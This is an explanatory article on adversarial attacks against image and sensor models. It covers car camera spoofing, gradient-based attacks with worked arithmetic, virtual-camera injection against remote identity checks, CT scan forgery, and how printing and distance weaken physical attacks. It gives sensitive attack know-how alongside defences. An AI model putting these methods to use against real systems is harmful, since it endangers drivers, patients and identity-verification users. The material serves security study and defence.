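# Digital and physical adversarial attacks: how access to the sensor limits the attacker

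## Where an attacker can reach the path from scene to model

An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. The model might label photographs, transcribe speech or find road signs in a car's video. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces early cases to 2004, when researchers got messages past spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs against neural networks, and one of them coined the term "adversarial example".

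*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the classic case, an image altered so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original, but the model gets it wrong. Random noise rarely has this effect, even when it is much stronger than the attacker's change, so the pattern of the change matters more than its size. The change can also be visible. Drivers can see a sticker on a stop sign, take it for graffiti and still read the sign correctly.

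The attacker's basic problem fits on one line. Let x be the input, y the correct answer and J(x, y) the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to y. The attacker looks for a change d that will

maximise J(x + d, y), with d in S,

where S is the set of changes the attacker allows. Kurakin and colleagues let every pixel change, but by no more than 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, because changes of that size look like faint noise if a viewer notices them at all. Another common choice of S is a patch, a pattern confined to one region but free to change strongly within it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead. The usual search methods follow the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would move the loss.

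The formula adds d directly to x, which assumes that the attacker can write to x. According to Kurakin and colleagues, all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks made that assumption. It suits a spam filter, where the sender supplies the message. It suits a car less well, because x comes from a camera and reaches the model at the end of a long path from the scene.

### From a road sign to a grid of numbers

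When a car drives towards a stop sign, sunlight reflected from the sign enters the camera's lens, which focuses it on the sensor chip. There a transducer, the part of a sensor that converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, turns the light into a weak voltage. Amplifiers strengthen the voltage, filters remove noise and a converter turns the result into numbers. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), divide a modern sensor into the transducer, these conditioning circuits, a communication interface and a power supply, and note that each can introduce its own weaknesses.

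*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) gives exact figures for one test car, a KIA Niro with an added front camera. Each frame has 1936 × 1216 pixels, with one byte per pixel. A colour mosaic covers the chip, so each block of four pixels records two green values, one red and one blue, and software estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. The camera sends the raw, uncompressed frame over the car's Ethernet network in 263 packets of pixel data. Many other cameras process the colour before sending the data. In both cases, software then resizes the picture to the model's input size and passes it to the model. The input channel is this whole path, from the scene to the numbers the model receives.

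Other software uses the model's output. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles and describes the standard design as a chain of perception, planning and control, in which each module relies on the output of the one before. A misread sign can therefore cause a wrong command to the brakes.

### Four points of access

*An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists the stages open to attack when a model is in use, from physical objects through sensor hardware, digital data and preprocessing to the model. An attacker can alter a stage directly or by altering any earlier stage. Four places matter in the stop sign example.

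The scene is the most exposed point on the path from scene to model. An attacker can paste a printed patch on a road sign and leave without going near the target car. The same patch is in view of every other car that comes down the road.

An attacker can send light, sound or radio waves into the sensor without altering the sign. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack in which a projector made a stop sign appear in a camera's picture, and an object detector found it. Optics rule out projecting a picture straight into a camera, so the attack used lens flare, the stray reflections that bright light causes inside a lens, and the camera's automatic exposure control. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulate sound that blurs the picture by disturbing the motion sensors of an image stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to the picture.

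An attacker who can get to the car itself has a third point of access, the body of the sensor. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose current version covers work up to 2025, describes an attack on traffic-light recognition in Tesla's Autopilot that uses translucent stickers on the lens to blur part of the image. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) also modifies the camera instead of the object. The attacker needs to reach the car only once, because the camera then views every sign through the sticker. However, the sticker must alter the image enough to mislead the model, but not so much that somebody notices a fault in the camera.

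An attacker who gets past the sensor can alter the image data directly. Peri and Wool assume an attacker who has broken into another computer on the car's network, with no physical access to the car and no equipment at the roadside. Their tool injected forged packets into the video stream, which made a stop sign appear in frames of a road that had none. In one variant the forgery covered less than 10% of the frame, and a standard detector still recognised the sign. The detector was right about its input, since the forged frame did contain a stop sign. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker in a similar position who hides real objects instead of adding false ones. The attacker's own detector finds the target object in each frame, and the attack alters only that region so that the car's software misses the object.

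In their survey, Wei and colleagues classify attacks as digital if they change pixels after the camera has formed the image, and as physical if they come earlier. They count films placed in front of the lens as physical. Sahu and colleagues use three classes, reserving "physical" for altered objects in the environment and adding "physics-based" for attacks that use sound or electromagnetic waves to exploit the hardware. The two schemes are easy to reconcile because a physics-based attacker, like a physical one, does not alter the data directly.

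Electromagnetic interference is hard to classify as digital or physical. In the version that Sahu and colleagues simulate, it distorts the image between the capture unit and the processing unit, after the light has become an electrical signal. It still makes sense to call this a physical attack, because the attacker has a transmitter but cannot set chosen pixels to chosen values.

### What the attacker chooses and what the model receives

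A digital attacker with full control of the data chooses x′ = x + d, and x′ is what the model receives. A physical attacker chooses something else, an object or a signal z, and the model receives

T(z, scene),

where T stands for the channel. T covers distance, viewing angle, weather, lens, chip and software, and it varies from one capture to the next.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treat the channel as a transformation drawn at random from a distribution. For a coloured pattern on a solid object, they show that a simple version of the transformation is linear:

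T(z, scene) = Mz + b.

Here z lists the colours of the pattern, M determines which spots of the pattern contribute to which pixels, and b is the background. For a sticker on a stop sign, z lists the ink colours on the sticker, and b includes the pole, the sky and the parked cars, which the sticker does not change. M changes as the car moves. From far away, many spots of ink blend into one pixel, so two different stickers can produce the same picture, and there are pictures that no sticker can produce.

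This changes the problem the attacker has to solve. A digital attacker needs one d that works on one x. A physical attacker needs a single z that works across many values of T, most of which nobody can predict exactly, and so the sensible aim is a high average:

maximise the average of J(T(z, scene), y) over the likely T, with z in Z,

where Z is the set of things the attacker can actually make or emit. Suppose an attack depends on darkening one pixel by three steps out of 255. In a file that is trivial. On a real sign a passing cloud may change the same pixel by more than that.

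The formula also covers the other physical routes. For a projector, z is a pattern of light and T includes lens flare. For a film on the lens, z moves with the camera and disturbs the same part of the frame at any distance from the sign, while the sign moves across the frame and grows. The attacker therefore faces less variation in T, but the film has to work against whatever scene lies behind it.

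Full control of x′ is an idealisation as well. Peri and Wool's attacker had no time to intercept, edit and forward the current frame, so the tool pasted the sign into rows copied from the previous frame. Even so, the pixels of the pasted sign arrived exactly as the attacker had set them, unaltered by a lens or weather.

### Access and knowledge

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much an attacker knows about a model, not whether the attacker can reach it with a sticker, a projector or a network cable. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know these and may have to design the attack on a surrogate, a model of the attacker's own, in the hope that the attack transfers to the target.

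The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues shows why an attacker's knowledge of a model and access to it need separate treatment. They knew every weight of their target, an image classifier called Inception v3, and used the weights to compute their adversarial images. They then printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the classifier the photographs, so their only access to it was through the camera.

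In Peri and Wool's attack, by contrast, the attacker writes pixels into the stream but needs no knowledge of the detector's weights, because any usable detector will respond to a clear picture of a stop sign.

Published threat models mostly separate what an attacker can control from what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues do so, but their entry for altering a deployed model's inputs, "testing data control", does not distinguish an attacker with a sticker from one on the network. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) comes closer to making that distinction by listing access to sensor data as a separate capability. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already pointed out in *SoK* (2016) that an attacker who has the model can be much stronger than another who faces the same attack surface, meaning the same set of places to attack.

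The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the distinction between digital and physical attacks to question the point of digital white-box attacks. Such an attacker needs access to the data stream and the exact model, and anyone with that access might as well change the prediction directly. This objection is fair where the data and the output are equally protected, but in a car they may not be. Peri and Wool argue that the network carrying the camera's video is less protected than the one carrying commands to the brakes, and that it is hard to bring a moving vehicle to a safe stop by direct command. It is easier to use the video to show the car a stop sign and let its own software brake.

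### Why a sensor cannot check the source of a signal

An attack signal is in-band if it is of the kind and range that the sensor was built to measure, and out-of-band otherwise. Visible light from a projector is in-band for a car's camera. Infrared light is out-of-band if the camera is meant to record only what people can see, though the chip may still respond to it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give ultrasound picked up by a microphone as a similar example. They require that an out-of-band attack leave the measured quantity unchanged. Holding a flame to a temperature sensor does not qualify because it changes the temperature being measured.

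Xiao and colleagues divide out-of-band signals into two types. Signals of the first type are the physical kind the sensor is built to measure but fall outside its range, such as ultrasound at a microphone meant for 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Signals of the second type are a different physical kind, such as a laser beam that makes a microphone register sound. Their definition of range includes strength as well as frequency, so they count light strong enough to saturate an optical sensor as out-of-band. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) classifies signals by frequency, so it counts a bright LED that blinds a light sensor as in-band.

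The distinction between in-band and out-of-band signals matters most for defence. A manufacturer can try to filter out ultrasound or infrared because the sensor doesn't need them, but this kind of filter can't remove an in-band attack signal without also removing the real signal.

In neither case can the sensor tell who sent the signal. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, write the transducer's output under attack as

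output = k × f(real signal + false signal),

where f is the sensor's normal response and k a constant. The two signals add up before anything measures them, and the sum carries no mark of where its parts came from. Digital messages can carry such a mark. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it. A stop sign has no key, and light reflected from it has no tag.

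Cryptographic authentication can protect an image only after the sensor has converted it to digital data. MIPI, an industry group that writes interface standards for camera chips, has published a security framework for cars that authenticates image data from the sensor chip to the processor. It would expose forged packets like Peri and Wool's, whose attack assumes a link without cryptographic protection, and it can also help a car reject a counterfeit camera. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) judge in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks and a harder time against physical ones, and this kind of protection is one reason to agree. Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign, because the chip records the sticker along with the sign and the frame goes out with a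 valid tag.

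## Changing the data directly: what digital access allows and who has it

An attacker with digital access can write to x, the list of numbers the model receives, and so only has to find a good change d. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a method for finding one in a single calculation.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε steps of brightness. The sum grows most if the attacker uses the full ε everywhere, brightening pixels with positive weights and darkening pixels with negative ones. For n pixels with weights of average size m, the sum grows by

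ε × m × n.

A larger picture has more pixel values (n) but the same limit on the change to each one (ε), so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough for the same trick to work with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

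The gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) has one entry per pixel, and backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass through the network. The sign function then turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. Finally, the attacker clips the result, setting any value above 255 to 255 and any value below 0 to 0, because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the altered picture has to stay within the range of valid inputs.

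A toy stop sign detector with four pixels shows the arithmetic. It computes a score

s = 0.04x₁ − 0.03x₂ + 0.02x₃ − 0.05x₄ − 3.4

and turns it into a probability of a stop sign, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It reports a sign if the probability is above 50%, which means a score above zero. The attacker sets ε to 10.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Gradient of the loss | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +0.04 | −0.011 | 110 |
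| 2 | 80 | −0.03 | +0.008 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | +0.02 | −0.005 | 190 |
| 4 | 40 | −0.05 | +0.013 | 50 |

The gradient has the opposite sign to the weight, because brightening a pixel with a positive weight makes the correct answer more probable and so lowers the loss. The attack reduces the score from 1.0 to −0.4 and the probability from 73% to 40%, so the detector misses the sign.

Much smaller changes are enough in a real picture. A linear model might have 40,000 input values and weights that are all 0.00035 in size, a hundredth of the toy average. Moving every value by one step in the right direction shifts the score by 14, which would overturn almost any decision. Random noise of one step up or down typically shifts it by only about 0.07, because most of the contributions cancel. This is why an attacker's pattern overturns decisions that much stronger random noise does not change.

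Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. One neural network's error rate rose to 89.4%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A quarter of the range is a big change, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. A much smaller change was enough to fool the image classifier GoogLeNet on a photograph of a panda. That change was about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

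### Many small steps

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the fast method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change that works. The method is also weaker on curved functions, because it uses the gradient at the original picture, and the best direction for a pixel may have reversed by the time the pixel has moved ten steps.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation after each small step:

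x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))).

The Clip function moves a pixel back to the nearest allowed value if it is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets α, the change to each pixel per iteration, to one brightness level and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 when ε is 16.

The fast and iterated methods give different results if the toy detector is changed slightly, so that darkening pixel 1 by a steps changes the score by −0.04a + 0.005a² instead of −0.04a. The gradient at the original picture stays the same, so the fast method produces the same altered picture. But at a = 10, darkening pixel 1 now changes the score by −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1, which helps the detector. The score ends at 0.1, and the detector still reports the sign, with a probability of 52%. The iterated method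 darkens pixel 1 by only four steps, because the slope there is zero, and moves the other three pixels by the full ten. The score ends at −0.08, the probability is 48%, and the attack succeeds.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 photographs. The fast method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until it reached 32. An iterated version, which pushed each photograph towards the classifier's least likely label, made the classifier mislabel most photographs at a fairly small ε. These figures are for image files, and printed copies lose some of the effect.

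### Repeatable trials and query feedback

The iterated method relies on conditions that digital access provides. A pixel that the attacker sets to 111 stays at 111. The picture is the same at step 20 as at step 1, so the attacker can optimise for that one picture, and the detector will normally give the same answer if it receives the same file later. The attack's narrow success in the bent example depends on all of these conditions. If pixel 4 came out two steps darker than planned, the score would rise by 0.1 and the detector would report the sign again.

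Repeatable trials also help an attacker who does not know the weights. Suppose an online service runs the original toy detector and returns its probability. The attacker sends the picture, then four copies, each with a different pixel one step brighter. Brightening pixel 1 raises the probability from 73.1% to 73.9%, and brightening pixel 2 lowers it to 72.5%. After five queries the attacker knows which way to move every pixel. This use of a model's answers is called query feedback. A photograph has far too many values to test one at a time, so practical methods change many pixels at once and estimate the direction from the combined effect. Even if the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

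An attacker can also compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on its own weights, and 40.9% of those computed on a related network that they had trained to resist such attacks. An attacker without the weights lost about half the effect in that case, but could check each example by submitting it to the target.

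### Files that users supply by design

Many systems accept data from anyone, so an attacker can change the input digitally without breaking into anything. Spam filters and malware detectors examine messages and programs whose authors may have designed them to avoid detection, and a photo service classifies the pictures that its users upload.

An attacker who uploads a file has almost full control over the data the model receives, though the service may resize or compress the file first. This processing is usually the same each time, so the attacker can include it when calculating the attack or discover its effect by trial. Cryptographic protection of the upload doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker is the account holder.

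The operator can limit the feedback. If the toy service rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, the effects of one-step changes to pixels 2 and 3 would no longer show in the output. The effect of a ten-step change would still show, so rounding slows the attack without stopping it. A cap on queries per account has a similar effect, as long as opening another account is difficult.

### Remote identity checks

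A bank that opens accounts online may ask applicants to film their face and an identity document with their own phone or computer. Because the camera belongs to the person being checked, that person can attack the check physically or digitally.

In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something false in front of the camera, such as a mask, a printed photo or a screen. In a data injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with another video stream. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body, defines an injection attack as replacing the capture device's sample with another before the system extracts features. An attacker can use the same deepfake, a synthetic video of somebody's face, in either attack.

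In the slide set *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), the specification's editor, explains why attackers would rather avoid the screen. Filming a screen lowers image quality, and good liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera, easily recognises screens. An injected video loses little or no quality. In a US government test of 18 systems for detecting presentation attacks, the best system let none of the attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. This offers some support for Carta's explanation, although a buyer may well end up with a worse system.

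Identity documents are a weaker point. Only one of seven document checkers in the same test programme met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One reason is that documents rely on features that an official can feel or examine under ultraviolet light but that an ordinary video cannot show, according to *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 paper from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI. The agencies recommend reading the document's chip where the law allows it.

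A common tool for injection is the virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as an ordinary camera but plays whatever video the user chooses. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, describe two versions of the attack. The attacker can play a prepared video of the victim, which fails if the check requires an unexpected movement. Or the attacker can film their own face and use software to replace it with the victim's in real time, which lets them respond promptly and naturally when asked to turn their head. Either version can succeed even when the face recognition model correctly identifies the face in the video, as the detector did with Peri and Wool's forged stop sign.

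Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, at the company Verigram, tested the camera's behaviour instead of examining the video. Their web page requested various picture heights and frame rates, some of them absurd, and recorded how the camera responded and how long it took. In one pair of sessions, a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to change to a height of 640 pixels, because real hardware had to adjust. They trained models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Each model scored above 0.9 on AUC, the chance that the model rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session. Guessing would score 0.5. The test is therefore useful as one layer of defence, but virtual cameras don't have to respond quickly, and their programmers could add a delay.

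It is hard to say how often attackers try injection. The 2,812 attacks' share of the total depends on how Kurmankhojayev and colleagues assembled their dataset, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Carta's slides cite growth rates from iProov, which sells identity checks, and from the analyst firm Gartner, but give no starting number, so readers can infer little about scale. The agencies are concerned more about how easily attackers can repeat an attack. Someone has to wear a mask for each attempt, whereas an attacker with a working injection method can run it many times from a distance.

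### Standards for detecting injection

CEN's specification covers both the false data and the method of getting them into the system. A laboratory first looks for an attack that works, then tries to reproduce it. It rates the attack by factors including time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it. Carta describes three levels of testing (basic, substantial and high) and warns that no system is invulnerable.

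CEN's specification is voluntary, but European rules are starting to rely on it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, sets requirements for identity checks in *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025). According to ANSSI and BSI, this document requires tests against CEN's specification, and against an ISO standard for presentation attacks, from the end of 2026. From 19 August 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's document the reference for checking people who apply for qualified certificates, which back electronic signatures with special legal standing. In 2025, ANSSI and BSI still saw gaps, above all the lack of common European tests for the part of an identity check that examines the document.

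The worldwide standard, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (ISO/IEC 25456), builds on the European text and is still a working draft. In February 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update reported an expert's estimate that it would need almost two more years to mature. CEN's European version remains in use, and SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is a Swedish edition with the same scope.

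### Medical scans and the cable behind the scanner

Hospitals store scans on a network and send them between machines, so an attacker can change a scan in storage or in transit. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds or removes evidence of lung cancer in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images.

A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. That is too many for the attack's neural network to process at once, so the software cuts out a cube 32 voxels on each side and blanks a smaller cube, 16 voxels on each side, in its centre. The network, called a generator, fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The software then adds noise like that in the rest of the scan, blends the edges and pastes the cube back. Mirsky and colleagues trained the generator alongside a second network that learned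 to distinguish its output from real tissue, which forced the generator to improve. They trained one such pair on growths of 10 to 16 millimetres, to add cancers, and another on tiny harmless growths, to remove cancers.

Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the experiment. Mirsky and colleagues had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. The radiologists found cancer in 99% of the cases with added growths and declared 94% of the patients whose cancers had been erased from the scans healthy. According to the paper, the altered scans also fooled an AI screening model every time, although it had won a million-dollar competition. The paper's detailed table gives somewhat lower success rates for removals, at 81 of 90 readings by the radiologists and 26 of 30 by the AI.

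Warning the radiologists helped only somewhat. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about the attack, they read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals, though these percentages are rough because the trial had just five scans of each kind. The quality of the forgery also mattered. When the attack pasted in a saved image of a real cancer, one of the radiologists spotted all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake.

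An attacker who controls the data can insert convincing false evidence that will mislead both the doctor and the screening model. CT-GAN did this without using the model's gradient. By contrast, a faint pattern computed for one model would probably not change the doctor's reading.

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get at a hospital's scan data, with the hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to place a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network, and then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's system sent the images twice, once without encryption and once using a protocol that normally encrypts but left the content readable. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". Old equipment often cannot handle encryption,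 and some hospitals assume that a network without a direct internet connection does not need it.

The cable attack required a visit to the hospital, but it still counts as digital because it changes recorded data. Peri and Wool accessed the same kind of link in a car without a visit.

### What a signature proves

Encryption between machines protects a scan while it travels. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner also sign each scan, which protects the stored file too. Like the tags that can authenticate a car's camera data, a signature reveals tampering, and changing even one voxel makes the check fail. The viewing program can check the signature with a public key, so it doesn't have to store a secret one. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital imaging system that used them.

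The alternatives they considered have drawbacks. A watermark, a hidden signal that tampering would damage, adds noise that may interfere with diagnosis. A method that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise did not work on their altered scans without adaptation, because the computation that builds a CT image from X-ray measurements changes the noise.

A phone or webcam could sign its pictures in the same way. With attested capture, the device also signs a statement about itself, for instance that it is running the manufacturer's unmodified camera software. If a bank sends a fresh random number for the device to include in the signature, an old recording will fail the check. This would block an ordinary virtual camera, which has no valid key.

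A valid signature proves that a device with the right key signed the data and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that the data were genuine when signed. If a phone signs a picture after other software has handled it, malicious software may already have swapped the picture, and a camera altered before delivery can sign false pictures from its first day. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported in 2026 that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation inside the camera possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon. Many consumer cameras have no such protection, and CEN's specification does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic hardware.

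Even a perfect signing camera will sign a picture of a screen playing a deepfake, just as it would sign a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it. The signature is valid because it certifies only that a genuine camera took the picture and nobody changed it. Telling whether the camera recorded a face or a screen is the job of presentation attack detection. Signing does make the attacker's job harder, because the deepfake has to pass through a display, a lens and a sensor chip, and it may pick up reflections, lose fine detail or show the display's pixel grid.

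## What printing, distance and cameras destroy

A physical attacker has to turn a pattern of numbers into an object, and the target's camera then turns the object back into numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey*, call these steps manufacturing and re-sampling, and consider them the main reasons physical attacks differ from digital ones. Each step loses part of the pattern, because a printer cannot mix every colour and a camera cannot resolve every printed dot. Audio attacks go through the same steps, with a loudspeaker in place of the printer, and air and echoes alter the sound before it reaches the microphone.

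### The first measurements

In 2016 nobody knew whether an adversarial image would still fool a neural network after passing through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered photographs beside the originals on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. Software used markers in the corners of each page to straighten the picture, then cut out the photographs for the Inception classifier. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, but deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance or lighting. They tested the fast method, the iterated method and its least-likely-label version at four strengths each (ε of 2, 4, 8 and 16), with 102 images per condition.

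Their measure was the destruction rate:

destruction rate = attacks that fail after printing and photographing ÷ attacks that worked on the file.

An attack works on the file if the classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly. Printing and photographing the altered version destroys the attack if the classifier labels the photograph correctly. If 50 altered files fool the classifier and it labels the photographs of 10 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 20%.

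| Method and strength | Correct labels, altered files | Correct labels, photos of altered prints | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast, ε = 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Iterated, ε = 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely label, ε = 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
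| Least likely label, ε = 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |

The least-likely-label method at ε = 8 fooled the classifier on every digital file. Once the altered images were printed and photographed, the classifier got 69.6% of them right, not far below the 76.5% it got on photographs of unaltered prints. The fast method at ε = 16 fooled the classifier much less often on the files, but printing and photographing undid only 12.5% of its successes.

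Unlike the fast method, the iterated methods recalculate as they go, so the best value for one pixel depends on the exact values of many others. These dependencies, which Kurakin and colleagues call "subtle co-adaptations", strengthen the attack as long as every pixel keeps its value, but printing and photographing shift all the values a little. Against the toy detector, an error of two steps in one pixel also undid the iterated attack.

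An attacker can also choose which pictures to attack, so Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence. This helped the fast method, but the iterated method's destruction rate at ε = 16 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They attribute this to iterated methods often reaching very high confidence through those same co-adaptations. Choosing the most confident errors would then favour the most delicate patterns.

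These rates come from small samples. The rate for the fast method at ε = 16 is based on only about 50 images, so each image changes it by about two percentage points. The gap between 12.5% and 86.3% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table may be.

To find out what undid the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues also applied one change at a time to 1,000 image files. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and iterated attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, including up to 80% or 90% of the attacks made with the iterated methods.

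### Ink, surface and light

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours in an image file. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the printed and requested colours was 14.4, on a scale where people can just about see a difference of 1. The printed colours also had about 46% less chroma, meaning they were closer to grey.

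An attacker who first measures which colours the printer can produce can design a patch that loses less colour in printing. Shrestha and colleagues compared two patches for vehicle roofs, one limited to colours their printer could produce. In simulated aerial pictures, the printable patch was clearly stronger against three of six models that label every pixel, and weaker against two of four object detectors, so duller colours don't always weaken an attack. When they put printed decals on model vehicles, no attack succeeded, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that their simulation predicted.

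A patch optimised only in digital form generally fails once printed, according to *TRAP* (2026), which tests patches against models that control robots. Wang and colleagues expect a high-resolution printer and smooth art paper to preserve more of the pattern. Variation between printers is one reason why researchers find it hard to repeat each other's experiments, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

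Ink has no brightness of its own. To a first approximation, a camera pixel records

light falling on the surface × share that the ink reflects + glare.

Suppose two inks reflect 20% and 60% of the light. In light of strength 200, the camera records them as 40 and 120, a gap of 80. In shade, at strength 50, the readings are 10 and 30, a gap of 20. If the surface is glossy and reflects a bright patch of sky, the glare might add 150 to both readings in full light. They would then be 190 and 270, but the scale ends at 255, so the camera would record 190 and 255, a gap of 65.

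Automatic exposure corrects for much of the change in overall light, but not for a shadow or reflection that covers half the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues found that uniform changes in brightness did little harm to adversarial examples.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches on car roofs and filmed them from above. In a car park, one patch reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present to 21% of the normal level in shade, but only to 51% in sunlight. In another test, in a side street, confidence fell to 25% of the normal level in both shade and sunlight. Their figures do not separate glare from the other effects of sunlight.

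### Angle, blur and the resolution limit

A sign's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle. At 60 degrees from straight on, it looks half as wide, so the camera has half as many pixels across it to record the pattern.

Poor focus or movement during the exposure can blur the image, which mixes neighbouring parts of the pattern. If a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels (the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the chip) turns at 10 degrees per second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears over about 3.5 pixels. Any detail narrower than that in the direction of the turn largely disappears.

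Even a perfectly sharp, still camera has a resolution limit. The number of pixels that an object spans is

focal length in pixels × size of the object ÷ distance.

With the same camera, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans 2,000 × 0.75 ÷ 50 = 30 pixels at 50 m, and a detail 2 cm wide spans 2,000 × 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.8 pixels. At 10 m, the sign spans 150 pixels and the detail spans 4.

At 50 m, each pixel covers a 2.5 cm square of the sign and records roughly the average colour in it. Suppose the attacker has printed a chequerboard of 5 mm squares in black and white, the strongest contrast a printer can produce. Each pixel then covers 25 squares, 12 or 13 of them white, so every pixel records nearly the same grey.

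The loss is similar in aerial images. Shrestha and colleagues designed a patch 2 m wide with 256 × 256 dots, to be photographed from a height at which one pixel covers 5.6 cm. The patch spans about 36 pixels each way, so fewer than 1,300 pixels have to represent more than 65,000 dots.

Software often reduces the resolution further. Frames in Peri and Wool's test car were 1,936 pixels wide. If software shrank them to 448 pixels wide, the sign at 50 m would be about seven pixels wide in the model's input.

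### Noise, processing and compression

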